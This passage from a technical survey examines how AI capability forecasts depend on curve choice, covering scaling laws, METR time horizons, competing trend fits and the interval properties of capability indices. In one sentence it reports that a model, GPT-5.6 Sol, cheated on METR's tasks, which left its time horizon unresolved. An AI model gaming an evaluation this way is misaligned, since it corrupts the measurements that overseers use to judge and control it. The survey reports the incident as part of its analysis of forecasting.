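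Logit mixing gave the best Delphi forecasts but depended on repeated training runs. Its average error over nine choices of which models to fit was 3.3 points with up to three runs at each compute level, and 10.2 points with only the original run at each level. The method also needs a suitable teacher. For the commercially released families, the researchers used a larger model from the same family as the teacher, and the forecasts were poor. All three kinds of hint require correct solutions, which are harder to obtain for the most difficult benchmarks.

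### Separate curves for each question

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, drop the assumption that a whole benchmark follows one logistic curve. They estimate a capability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each question, then assume that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

- C = a·ln(X) + b
- score = average over questions of σ(α_j(C − D_j))

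The logistic curve now applies only to single questions, and the benchmark's curve is whatever shape their average happens to have.

Truong and colleagues fit the probability that a model gives to the correct choice, rather than whether its answer is right or wrong, with a beta distribution for the errors. A model that raises that probability from 5% to 20% has improved, even if it still picks the wrong answer. In simulations of the simplest version, in which all questions have the same slope, two models were enough to recover the question difficulties accurately, compared with at least 64 when answers were marked right or wrong.

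They tested the method on 6,612 checkpoints of models with between 4 million and 1 billion parameters, trained on 25 different data mixtures. They used runs on five of the mixtures to estimate each question's difficulty and slope. For runs on the other 20, the method selected 50 questions per benchmark to suit each model's estimated capability. The paper calls this a 99.9% reduction, but that figure is correct only for 50 of the 37,682 questions in total. Using 50 questions on each of ten benchmarks means using 500, a 98.7% reduction.

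The goal was to predict which of two data mixtures would give the better 1-billion-parameter model, so the results show how accurately the mixtures were ranked, not how large the prediction errors were.

| Benchmarks | Result |
|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, MMLU | About as good as the two-step method fitted to the probability of the correct choice, and better than the other methods |
| CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA, PIQA, SocialIQA | Better than all the other methods |
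| BoolQ, HellaSwag, WinoGrande | No useful trend |

On the last three, nearly all the questions had similar estimated difficulties and slopes, so the method had little variation to use. The estimated capabilities did carry over from easy questions to hard ones. For example, capabilities measured on ARC-Easy predicted the scaling curve on ARC-Challenge without any responses from the tested models to the harder questions.

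This could help with benchmarks on which small models' scores look flat, but only once someone has measured the difficulty of the questions using other models, which isn't possible for a new benchmark that no existing model can do. The largest model in the test was very small by current standards, so the linear relationship between capability and log compute is untested at the scale where developers would most want to use it.

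### A learned predictor

In response to their own finding, Lourie, Hu and Cho replaced the fixed curve with a small neural network, which they developed with two colleagues (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*). The network takes a model's accuracies from the first 20% of its training run, along with the probabilities that the model assigns to 256,000 tokens of text. It predicts the accuracy at any later point in the run and gives a range for each prediction. They trained it on 144 public training runs, each evaluated on 66 tasks.

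The network's average error on runs excluded from its training data was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for a logistic curve that predicts accuracy from loss. It also correctly ranked pairs of training runs 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the curve. Its predicted range from the 10th to the 90th percentile contained 77.6% of the actual scores, close to the intended 80%. Using the network instead of the curve reduced the error from 4.0 points to 0.5 on HellaSwag, but only from 6.5 to 5.3 on BoolQ.

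Hu and colleagues gave the logistic curve an advantage by supplying the true future loss, so it only had to perform the second step. But they fitted one logistic curve per task to other training runs and didn't adjust it to the first 20% of the run being predicted. Only the network could correct for a model that started 3 points above the curve. A version of the network that used only the early accuracies, and no loss data, achieved about 90% of the improvement. The gain may therefore come as much from the early scores as from the absence of a fixed shape. Shifting each logistic curve to match the start of the run would help separate the two explanations.

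The network's task is also easier than predictable scaling, because it uses the first fifth of the run it is forecasting. It can therefore help a developer decide whether to continue a run but not whether to start one. The networks that were most accurate on familiar runs also remained accurate on models of up to 12 billion parameters and on a model with a different architecture, where the logistic curve's error was about four times as high as on familiar runs.

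### Compute for reinforcement learning

Most of these forecasts stop at the end of pretraining, when a model has learned to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training favors the kinds of attempts that succeed. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fit the pass rate R during this stage with

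R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (X_mid/X)^B)

This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of compute. Its floor, R₀, is the pass rate at the start, A is its ceiling, X_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets the slope.

The largest test used a model with 8 billion parameters, trained for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to its pass rate on 1,000 held-out mathematics problems during the first 50,000 hours closely matched its pass rate during the second half of the run. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours also matched the results up to 45,000.

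The choice of curve made a large difference here. The alternative was the power law A − D/X^B, which approaches a ceiling A and has D as a fitted constant. The pass rate on the 100,000-hour run leveled off near 65%.

| Curve | Hours used for fitting | Predicted ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | 1,500 to 50,000 | 100% |
| Power law | 5,000 to 50,000 | 74% |
| Logistic | Either range | 64.5% |

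Plotted against the logarithm of compute, this power law is steepest at the start and then steadily flattens. It needs a small exponent to follow the long, nearly straight middle of the run, and that puts the ceiling far away. The logistic curve already has a straight middle. At high compute the two formulas become almost the same, and the power law found the right ceiling when Khatri and colleagues fitted it only to hours 30,000 to 60,000. They searched for the logistic ceiling only between 45% and 80%, so that curve couldn't have been as wrong as the power law, although 64.5% is well inside the range.

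Three repeated runs of a smaller version gave ceilings within 1.5 points of each other, and the researchers use 2 points as the margin of error. They leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours of each run, when the pass rate rises quickly in a way the curve doesn't fit.

Doubling the compute is a modest extrapolation, especially late in a run. With B at 2, about the value estimated for this recipe in shorter runs, a model that had made 90% of its eventual gain would reach 97% after a doubling. The forecasts are also for the rest of the same run, on the same kind of problems used in training.

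The fitted ceilings help compare training methods, because the method that is ahead early may not finish ahead. Larger batches (more problems per training step) slowed progress at first but led to a higher ceiling. Computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. However, such comparisons only work for stable methods. The researchers' original recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, which a smooth curve fitted to the earlier results would not have predicted.

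## Forecasting across developers from compute or release date

Most people outside AI companies don't have a set of small models of increasing size trained with the same recipe. To forecast the next models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, they have to fit a curve to models that different companies have already released. These models differ in data, training methods and post-training (the tuning that follows pretraining), so two models with the same training compute can score very differently. A curve fitted to them describes either the average model or the frontier, which is the best score achieved by a given date or with a given amount of compute.

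Compute is also correlated with release date. Ho and colleagues used three generations of Meta's Llama models to estimate that ten times the training compute adds about 0.39 of their capability units. Given that estimate, better methods add roughly 0.30 units a year at fixed compute, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 0.5. A model trained a year later with ten times the compute therefore gains about 0.7 units, and a curve fitted to compute alone attributes the whole gain to compute. Its forecasts hold up while compute and methods improve together, but if compute stopped growing, it would wrongly predict no progress. A curve fitted to release date combines the two effects, so its forecasts also become inaccurate if either compute growth or the improvement in methods speeds up or slows down.

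### Six routes from date or compute to a score

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of predicting frontier scores in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. Two of them go straight from release date or the logarithm of compute, x, to a benchmark score. The other four first predict an intermediate measure of capability, z:

- One step: score = σ(a·x + b)
- Two steps: z = c·x + d, then score = σ(e·z + f)

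Here σ is the logistic curve, and z is either PC-1, the first principal component of a model's scores on other benchmarks, or the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two models' answers. The other letters are fitted constants.

Substituting the straight line into the logistic curve gives σ(ec·x + ed + f), which is also a logistic curve in x. All six approaches therefore assume the same shape, so comparing them does not test whether a logistic curve is the right one. They differ in which data determine the slope and midpoint. The straight line is fitted only to frontier models, while the logistic step from z to the score is fitted to every model, which assumes that capability and score are related in the same way at the frontier as elsewhere.

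The backtest used 38 models and six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of scores. Pimpale and colleagues divided the models into four groups by release date. They fitted each approach to the oldest group to predict the next, then to the two oldest to predict the third, and so on. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error on frontier models, in percentage points.

| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
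|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date gave more accurate forecasts than compute with both two-step methods, and slightly less accurate ones with the one-step method. These differences rest on very few models, because each group contains only a handful at the frontier and some test periods lasted just two months. The backtest is therefore weak evidence about forecasts a year or more ahead.

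Release date did much worse in a separate test on all the models, including weak ones. Its error was 14.6 points, compared with 10.2 for compute, 8.0 for Elo and 6.8 for PC-1. Companies release small, cheap models alongside their best ones, so release date is a poor predictor of an ordinary model's performance.

For their actual forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues predicted Elo from release date, then benchmark scores from Elo. PC-1 had lower error than Elo, but it requires scores on many benchmarks, whereas nearly every well-known model has an Elo rating. Release dates are also easier to obtain than training compute, which most companies no longer publish.

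### How the 2025 forecasts have done

The forecasts cover SWE-bench Verified, Cybench and RE-Bench. A score of 1 on RE-Bench matches human experts. The "simple setup" is a plain agent that Pimpale and colleagues built, except on RE-Bench, where METR supplied the scores. "Best setups" also includes results from public leaderboards, where teams tune the software around the model.

| Benchmark | January 2026, simple setup | January 2026, best setups | Later milestone |
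|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% with best setups in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% with best setups in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | No forecast | 1.0 in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with the simple agent setup and 62% with the best public one. This gap is three times the backtest error, so a leaderboard result can test only the forecast for the best setup.

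The forecast can be checked against August 2025, partway to its target date. It is a logistic curve in release date, so the published figures of 87% in January 2026 and 90% around March imply roughly 76% to 79% for August. That month, a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (2025) put the best score at about 75%, slightly below the forecast. The same commenter noted that matching *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast progress, would have required 85% by the end of the month.

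The RE-Bench forecast may have underestimated progress. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, passed four of METR's five RE-Bench tasks on at least 86% of attempts. METR's pass marks differ from the average score in the forecast, so this doesn't establish that models had reached 1.0. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative, because most of the models they fitted came from before companies began training models to reason at length.

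### Estimating what is attainable with a given amount of compute

The best score at each level of compute can come from a lucky run or a model trained on the test questions. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimated a boundary that 98% of models fall below. They used thousands of open models from the same leaderboard and assigned each one the training compute of its base model.

Fitting such a boundary requires a lopsided measure of error. Squared error would pull the curve toward the average model. Pinball loss charges far more for a model above the curve than for one below it. For a score y and a boundary q,

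- loss = 0.98·(y − q) if y is above q
- loss = 0.02·(q − y) if y is below q

Suppose 100 models have similar compute, and 5 of them score above the boundary. Raising the boundary by one point reduces the loss by 0.98 for each of those 5 and adds 0.02 for each of the other 95. The total reduction is 4.9 and the total increase is 1.9, so the boundary moves up. If only 2 models score above it, the reduction and the increase are both 1.96, so the boundary stays where it is.

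Zhang and colleagues used a smoothed version, which has no sharp corner at y = q and is easier to minimize:

loss = ln(1 + e^(50(y − q)))/50 − 0.02·(y − q)

The smoothing pushes the boundary up a little. If every model at some level of compute had the same score, the smoothed loss would put the boundary 7.8 points above that score. The shift is smaller when scores are widely spread.

They compared four curves: a constant that ignores compute, a separate constant for each range of compute, a logistic curve with a fitted floor and height, and the monotone spline inside a logistic function described earlier. They fitted each curve to one period between 2022 and early 2025 and tested it on the next. The table averages three of these tests on six benchmarks. Calibration error is the absolute difference, in percentage points, between 98% and the share of models below the boundary.

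| Curve | Loss on the same period (×10⁻³) | Loss on the next period (×10⁻³) | Calibration error on the next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 5.35 | 6.23 | 3.60 |
| Constant in each range | 4.01 | 5.00 | 2.81 |
| Logistic | 4.08 | 4.93 | 2.21 |
| Spline inside a logistic | 4.00 | 4.92 | 2.41 |

The logistic curve and the spline perform almost equally well. The spline's loss is 2% lower on the models used for fitting and 0.2% lower on later ones, while the logistic curve is slightly better calibrated. These results do little to justify the spline's extra parameters.

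The loss measure partly explains the tie. A model 20 points below the boundary adds 0.004 to the loss, about as much as the average in the table, so models well below the boundary probably account for much of the total under any curve. Moving the boundary by one point changes each of their contributions by only 0.0002. The test also covered only the range of compute that the two periods shared. It shows that the boundary carries over to models released a few months later, but not whether it extrapolates to larger training runs, where the two curves could predict different results.

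On four of the six benchmarks, the share of later models below the boundary stayed within 2 points of the target. The main exception was MATH Lvl 5, a set of hard competition problems, where newer models kept scoring above the old boundary. A boundary fitted to all periods together gives an attainable score of 54% at 10^24 FLOP. But when Zhang and colleagues let the boundary depend on model size and release date, and added models released up to March 2026, the attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, which relies more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. For mathematics, a curve fitted to compute alone goes out of date quickly, whatever its functional form.

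### Extending the capability trend

Ho and colleagues forecast capability itself, which has no upper limit to complicate the curve. They fit a straight line to the models that were the most capable at release. The line rises by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67) and, if extended, reaches about 4.4 units in October 2028, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5.

To make that number easier to interpret, they fitted a second line that converts capability into METR's 50% time horizon:

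horizon in minutes = exp(3.69·C − 4.58)

The forecast for October 2028 is a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Converting capability to a horizon magnifies small differences in the trend, because each extra 0.1 units of capability lengthens the horizon by 45%.

Ho and colleagues also ran a backtest, in which a line fitted to data from before September 2024 slightly underestimated the following year's progress. They deliberately chose the hardest date for the method. OpenAI introduced reasoning models that month, and every model that advanced the frontier afterward was a reasoning model.

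A line with one bend, fitted to the same history, has a slope of 0.35 units a year until about April 2024 and 0.69 afterward. Continuing at 0.69 instead of 0.55 for three years adds 0.42 units, which makes the forecast horizon almost five times as long. The bend is uncertain, though, because the same procedure reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average in simulated data that had none.

The straight line has held up well so far. Its slope of 0.55 units a year is about 13 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Starting from GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025, that rate gives 164 by September 2026, and the interval for the slope gives a range of 162 to 167. The leading model that month, GPT-6 Astra, scored 166. The comparison is approximate because Epoch AI has since changed the benchmarks and the fitting method.

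Whether the trend has bent again depends on which models are included. METR concluded from Anthropic's internal data that the company's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.3 to 3 times). Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the data included three internal models better than any public one. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that it was reasonable to see a single jump at Claude Mythos and no change in the rate from public models alone, but that the internal models rule that out.

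A jump and a steeper slope can look identical at first. Suppose the old rate was 14 points a year. After six months, a one-time jump of 7 points followed by the old rate and a doubled rate with no jump both give a gain of 14 points. After two years, the gain is 35 points with the jump and 56 with the doubled rate.

### Four trends that fit METR's horizons

METR's forecasts assume that time horizons grow exponentially, so their logarithm rises in a straight line. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss fitted four trends to results for models up to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. He kept the same model of task difficulty and changed only the curve for ability over time. The table shows when each trend reaches a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years, which some forecasters associate with fully automated coding.

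| Trend in ability | Parameters | One month | 125 years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | September 2028 | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | 3 | November 2027 | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | 3 | January 2028 | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating S-curve | 4 | Almost never | Almost never |

The four fits differ by at most about 6 points in leave-one-out predictive density, and their calibration is nearly identical. Even a large difference in predictive density would mostly show that one fit interpolates past data better.

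Each interval is calculated as if its own curve were correct, so it doesn't reflect the disagreement between the curves. The straight line's interval for 125 years begins in June 2031, a year and a half after the quadratic's central date. An analyst who published only one of the curves would greatly overstate the certainty of the forecast.

METR's Thomas Kwa replied that results going back to 2019 should narrow the choice, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit best over the whole period. When Moss refitted the four trends with the older models included, the differences in predictive density shrank to about 3 points. The older data have a visible kink around 2024, which none of the four smooth curves follows well.

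The kink might reflect a change in what drives progress. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, an early 2026 analysis, estimates that time horizons are growing about 10-fold a year, up from about 3-fold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending and can no longer expand so quickly. None of Moss's four trends has a fast stretch between two slower ones.

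The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes also affects the trend, because horizons can grow quickly there with little gain in ability. By Lee's figures, the best horizon rose from 4 to 40 minutes between March 2023 and December 2024, and then to about 6 hours by December 2025. The first, tenfold increase took 21 months, and the second, ninefold increase took 12 months even though it was harder. Correcting for difficulty would therefore make the recent acceleration look larger.

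Errors in the task lengths affect the trend less than the horizons. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, while a systematic error in human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. In Moss's results, giving equal weight to the quadratic and the power law yields an expected date for an 80% horizon of 125 years of around June 2030 under the "typical" definition and April 2031 under the "marginal" one. Switching from the quadratic to the straight line moves either date by about three years or more.

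### A sigmoid that has already turned

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve with an adjustable ceiling directly to the horizons of 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve's inflection point, where growth begins to slow, fell on June 6, 2025. *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, a version of the same paper, also calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

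They also tried a model that multiplies a base capability by a reasoning capability, each with its own curve over time. The table gives the in-sample errors for the horizon.

| Curve | Mean squared error (minutes²) | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both sigmoids | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both splines | 512 | 23 minutes |
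| Base and reasoning, both exponentials | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

Only the single sigmoid was fitted by minimizing the error in this table, so it had a built-in advantage. METR's exponential was fitted by minimizing errors in the logarithm of the horizon, and the two-part models were fitted to passes and failures on individual tasks. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair.

Whether a curve is fitted to time horizons in minutes or to their logarithms largely determines the result. A 20% error is 0.4 minutes on a 2-minute horizon and 24 minutes on a 2-hour horizon. After squaring, the error on the longer horizon counts 3,600 times as much in a fit in minutes, while the two errors count equally in a fit to logarithms. A fit in minutes therefore gives almost no weight to models released before 2024, which provide most of the evidence for exponential growth.

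METR says on its results page that it doesn't use a logistic trend because it has seen no sign of growth slowing, and because the early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data can produce very different ceilings. Logistic growth is slower than exponential growth by a fraction equal to the current horizon divided by the ceiling. With a 2-hour horizon, growth is 1% slower if the ceiling is 200 hours and 0.01% slower if it is 20,000 hours, and neither difference is detectable when the horizons are uncertain by a factor of two.

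Ge and colleagues' sigmoid avoids that problem because it puts the latest models past the inflection point, which also makes it easy to test. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. METR had measured time horizons of 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. A curve passing close to both is at about 1 hour 40 minutes at its inflection point in early June, so its ceiling is roughly three and a half hours.

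The inflection had not passed. Horizons were already above that ceiling when the paper appeared on February 9, 2026. METR had added GPT-5.2, at about 6 hours, five days before the paper appeared. Eleven days after it appeared, METR added Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, and even the bottom of that model's wide interval, 5 hours, is above the ceiling. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at about 16 hours according to Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. METR measured these models on a larger set of tasks than Ge and colleagues used, but that seems unlikely to explain a fourfold difference.

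The two-part model, which puts the inflection of base capability in November 2024 and that of reasoning in June 2026, is harder to reject. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so the two forecasts couldn't be told apart using the horizons measured that spring. By summer, METR's tasks had become too short for the best models. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. It also reports that METR couldn't settle on a time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol in June because the model cheated. The estimate was 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those attempts, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success.

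The limited evidence since July weighs against a plateau. METR's November update found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest faster progress in the past year.

The failure of Ge and colleagues' curve does not refute their broader argument. They prove that a product of evenly spaced sigmoids keeps growing quickly until the last inflection point and then levels off. A series of separate breakthroughs can therefore look like one long exponential. On this view, extending the exponential assumes that more breakthroughs will arrive at regular intervals, and fitting a curve to past horizons can't show whether they will.

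### Reporting several curves

When held-out error doesn't show which candidate curve is better, a forecaster can publish all of them or combine them into a weighted mixture. Publishing them separately is better when readers may hold strong views about the curve's shape. If the forecast has to be a single number, a mixture accounts for the uncertainty about shape better than the curve that happened to fit best.

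The mixture should average the curves' probabilities. If Moss's crossing dates are roughly normally distributed, the chance of a 125-year horizon by the end of 2030 is under 1% on the straight line, about 87% on the quadratic, about 70% on the power law and zero on the saturating curve. With equal weights, the combined chance is about 40%. Averaging the crossing dates would fail because the saturating curve has none. Averaging the horizons would let the fastest curve dominate. If two curves predict 100 hours and 10,000 hours, their arithmetic mean is 5,050 hours, while their geometric mean is 1,000.

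Choosing the weights is harder. Turning a difference of 6 in log predictive density directly into weights would favor the better curve by about 400 to 1, far too large a ratio for curves this similar. Equal weights are a reasonable start unless a backtest, or an argument about what drives progress, favors one shape. Moss says the choice rests mostly on prior beliefs.

A mixture can't correct an error that all its curves share, and all of these trends extrapolate performance on tasks that a computer can grade. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reports that the 80% horizon on real work inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. In METR's November update, its staff considered none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful. Forecasts can also be too low for reasons other than the curve. In Planned Obsolescence's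 *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, a METR employee found that forecasts made on January 14, 2026 for the whole year already looked much too conservative a month later.

New results should change the weights. Suppose an analyst in early February 2026 gave equal weight to Ge and colleagues' sigmoid and to an exponential with a doubling time of 4.3 months. Starting from GPT-5, the exponential predicts a time horizon of about 6 hours for a leading model that month, and the sigmoid predicts about 3.4. Opus 4.6 was then estimated at 12 hours. Judging by the lower half of its interval, and ignoring the scatter of models around the trend, that result is about 16 times as likely under the exponential, so the weights would move from 50:50 to about 94:6.

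## How the curve sets the capability scale

A straight-line trend in capability, such as the 0.55 units a year that Ho and colleagues measured, assumes that every unit is the same amount of progress, as does any claim that progress has sped up or slowed down. Benchmark scores alone can't establish that the units are equal, because the distance between two models depends on the curve assumed in the fit.

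### Order and distance

An ordinal scale gives only an order. Finishing places in a race, for example, show that one runner beat another, but not by how much. An interval scale also has equal steps. In Celsius, going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same rise in temperature as going from 20 to 30. Ratios such as "twice as hot" make no sense in Celsius because its zero is arbitrary. They need a ratio scale such as Kelvin, which starts at absolute zero.

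Capability estimates also have no true zero, so percentage differences between them are meaningless. For example, GPT-5's estimate is 46% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on Ho and colleagues' scale but 15% higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

To claim that model A beats model B, we only need a scale that ranks the models. To claim that progress doubled in speed, we also need the scale to have equal intervals, because we are comparing the gains in two periods, usually over different parts of the scale. Shifting or stretching the whole scale leaves the ratio of the two gains unchanged, but stretching only part of it can change the ratio.

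### The same scores on a different scale

Every predicted score stays the same if we replace every capability C with g(C), where g is any increasing function, and replace each benchmark's curve with one that first undoes g and then applies the old curve.

The table shows the expected scores of five invented models, released a year apart, on two benchmarks. On the original scale, scores on both benchmarks follow logistic curves. The easy benchmark has a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 0.69, and the hard one has a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 1.39.

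| Year | C | 2^C | √C | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 20% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 33% | 6% |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 1.41 | 50% | 20% |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 1.73 | 67% | 50% |
| 5 | 4 | 16 | 2 | 80% | 80% |

Capability C starts at 0 and rises by 1 every year. On the 2^C scale, the yearly gains are 1, 2, 4 and 8, so progress accelerates. On the √C scale, they are 1, 0.41, 0.32 and 0.27, so progress slows down. All three scales (C, 2^C and √C) match the same ten scores.

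The 2^C scale doesn't need a more complicated curve. With K = 2^C and E = 2^D, the logistic curve becomes

score = 1/(1 + (E/K)^a), where a = α/ln 2

This form still has two parameters per benchmark. METR's success curve has the same form, with the time horizon as K and the task's length as E. Fits using C and K have exactly the same in-sample error, AIC, BIC and held-out error, unless the fit includes a penalty that depends on the scale. A good fit therefore can't show that a scale has equal intervals.

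Choosing between the scales requires a further assumption. Ho and colleagues' equation assumes that the curves for different benchmarks differ only by a shift or stretch along the capability axis. Both benchmarks in the example satisfy this on the C scale, where going from 20% to 50% takes as much capability as going from 50% to 80%. On the 2^C scale, the second gain takes four times as much capability as the first on the easy benchmark (12 units against 3), but only twice as much on the hard one (8 against 4). No shift or stretch turns one curve into the other, so the assumption rules out the 2^C scale, which the scores alone do not rule out.

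The choice of scale can also reverse a conclusion about whether cheap models are catching up. Fogelson and colleagues point out that researchers often choose metrics for ranking models correctly, even if the size of a difference means little. If a leading model improves from 99% to 99.9% while a cheaper one improves from 90% to 99%, the gap in accuracy shrinks from 9 points to 0.9, but the leader still makes a tenth as many errors. Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap eventually vanishes on any metric with an upper limit, even if the leader's compute grows exponentially faster, but never vanishes on a scale that rises with the logarithm of compute.

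### Lewis's argument

Gregory Lewis argued in August 2026 that the index's intervals come from modeling assumptions, much as IQ's do. Classical IQ tests rank people and then fit the ranks to a bell curve, so the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 by definition. In the index, the logistic curve sets the intervals.

Lewis doesn't think Epoch's choice of S-shaped curve matters much. Replacing the logistic curve with a clipped line would probably change individual models' index values and some rankings, but the broad order and the roughly steady rise over time should remain. Even the models' ranks, which discard the distances between them, correlate with the original index values at about 0.97.

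That correlation is weak evidence about changes in speed, though. If one set of capabilities follows a straight trend, with models evenly spaced, and a second set is the same except that the slope doubles halfway, the two sets still correlate at 0.99.

Lewis thinks it is riskier to assume that every benchmark shares one shape. Without that assumption, the fit can't distinguish a change in the models from an opposite change in the benchmarks. If progress slowed but each new benchmark covered a narrower range of capability than the last, models could still climb from 20% to 80% on each one as quickly as before. This is a realistic worry because designers build benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time.

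A commenter asked how the choice of curve could be a minor matter if this larger problem depends on it. Lewis replied that benchmarks are like rulers laid end to end, where uneven tick marks hardly affect a long measurement but differences in the rulers' lengths do. Lewis saw no reason why chess puzzles, science questions and coding tasks should all relate to general capability in the same way, and thought some of Epoch's plots of scores against the index looked more S-shaped than others. The plots are weak evidence, because a benchmark with few scores near 0% or 100% may not look S-shaped even if its curve is logistic.

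### Evidence for a usable scale

Epoch AI describes the index as linear. A 10-point gain should "in theory" be equally impressive from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150, and a change in the trend's slope means faster or slower progress. Since impressiveness is hard to measure, this linearity is closer to a definition than a finding. Epoch adds that other things people care about may not be linear in the index.

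The best evidence that the scale is useful is that it predicts METR's time horizon, a measure from outside the benchmarks, better than a typical single benchmark does. Ho and colleagues fitted their conversion from capability to time horizon on about 60% of the models that had both, and tested it on the rest. The R² for the logarithm of the horizon was 0.85, compared with 0.75 for GPQA Diamond scores alone and a median of 0.62 across the 18 single benchmarks with enough data.

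However, the agreement is with the logarithm of the horizon. Capability can't be linear in both the horizon and its logarithm, and the correlation doesn't show which of the two measures capability in equal steps. Lewis prefers the logarithm because, if capability were measured in minutes, the single update from Claude Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) to Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) would be a bigger advance than everything before it. On the logarithmic scale, that update was 1.3 doublings, compared with about 13 between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5. This argument relies on intuition about which advances were large, much like Epoch's appeal to impressiveness.

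The average rate of progress is also stable. Ho and colleagues dropped random sets of benchmarks 100 times and got a median rate of 0.54 units a year, with 95% of the results between 0.43 and 0.64. They also compared benchmarks that leading developers report results on with benchmarks they don't. Capability estimates from the reported benchmarks were only 0.12 units higher, or two to three months of progress, and the difference was not statistically significant. A few unusual benchmarks therefore don't drive the trend. But every refit used the logistic curve for every benchmark, so none of them tests the assumption that all benchmarks share the same curve shape.

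### The 2024 acceleration

The dispute matters in practice for the bend that Ho and colleagues found in the frontier trend, a 1.95-fold acceleration in April 2024. This was just short of their twofold threshold for flagging an acceleration, and including data from before 2023 lowered it to about 1.7. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a similar bend in the index, from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, a ratio of 1.85 (90% interval 1.3 to 3.1).

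The evidence ratio for that bend over a straight line is only about 2 to 1 after a small-sample correction (AICc), which is needed because the fit uses only 17 record-setting models. Epoch AI gives a ratio of 13.5 to 1, based on an AIC difference of 5.2 without that correction.

Epoch AI provided better evidence in April 2026 by comparing how well eight kinds of trend predicted later models. On three of four measures (the index, the logarithm of METR's horizon and a mathematics index), separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration.

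One explanation is that the models improved faster. According to Epoch AI, the index's trend is 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning ones. Reasoning models arrived five months after the estimated bend, but the dates are compatible. Epoch's line for reasoning models starts almost 5 points above the older line, and a continuous bent line can't include that jump. The two lines cross in February 2024 when extended backward, so a single bent line would have to turn upward before the reasoning models arrived.

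The rival explanation is that newer benchmarks have steeper slopes. Lewis found that the slopes of benchmarks released since 2024 average about 1.5 times those of older ones, or about twice without the penalty in the fit. Many of the new benchmarks test mathematics, coding or multi-step reasoning, which are strengths of reasoning models. The index may therefore have shifted toward measuring what those models do best.

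The fit estimates each benchmark's slope and allows for it, so steep slopes create a false acceleration only if those estimates are too low. If newer benchmarks are twice as steep as older ones but the penalty reduces the estimated ratio to 1.5, the fit will exaggerate gains on the newer ones by about a third. That would explain part of a 1.85-fold acceleration and leave a factor of about 1.4 unexplained.

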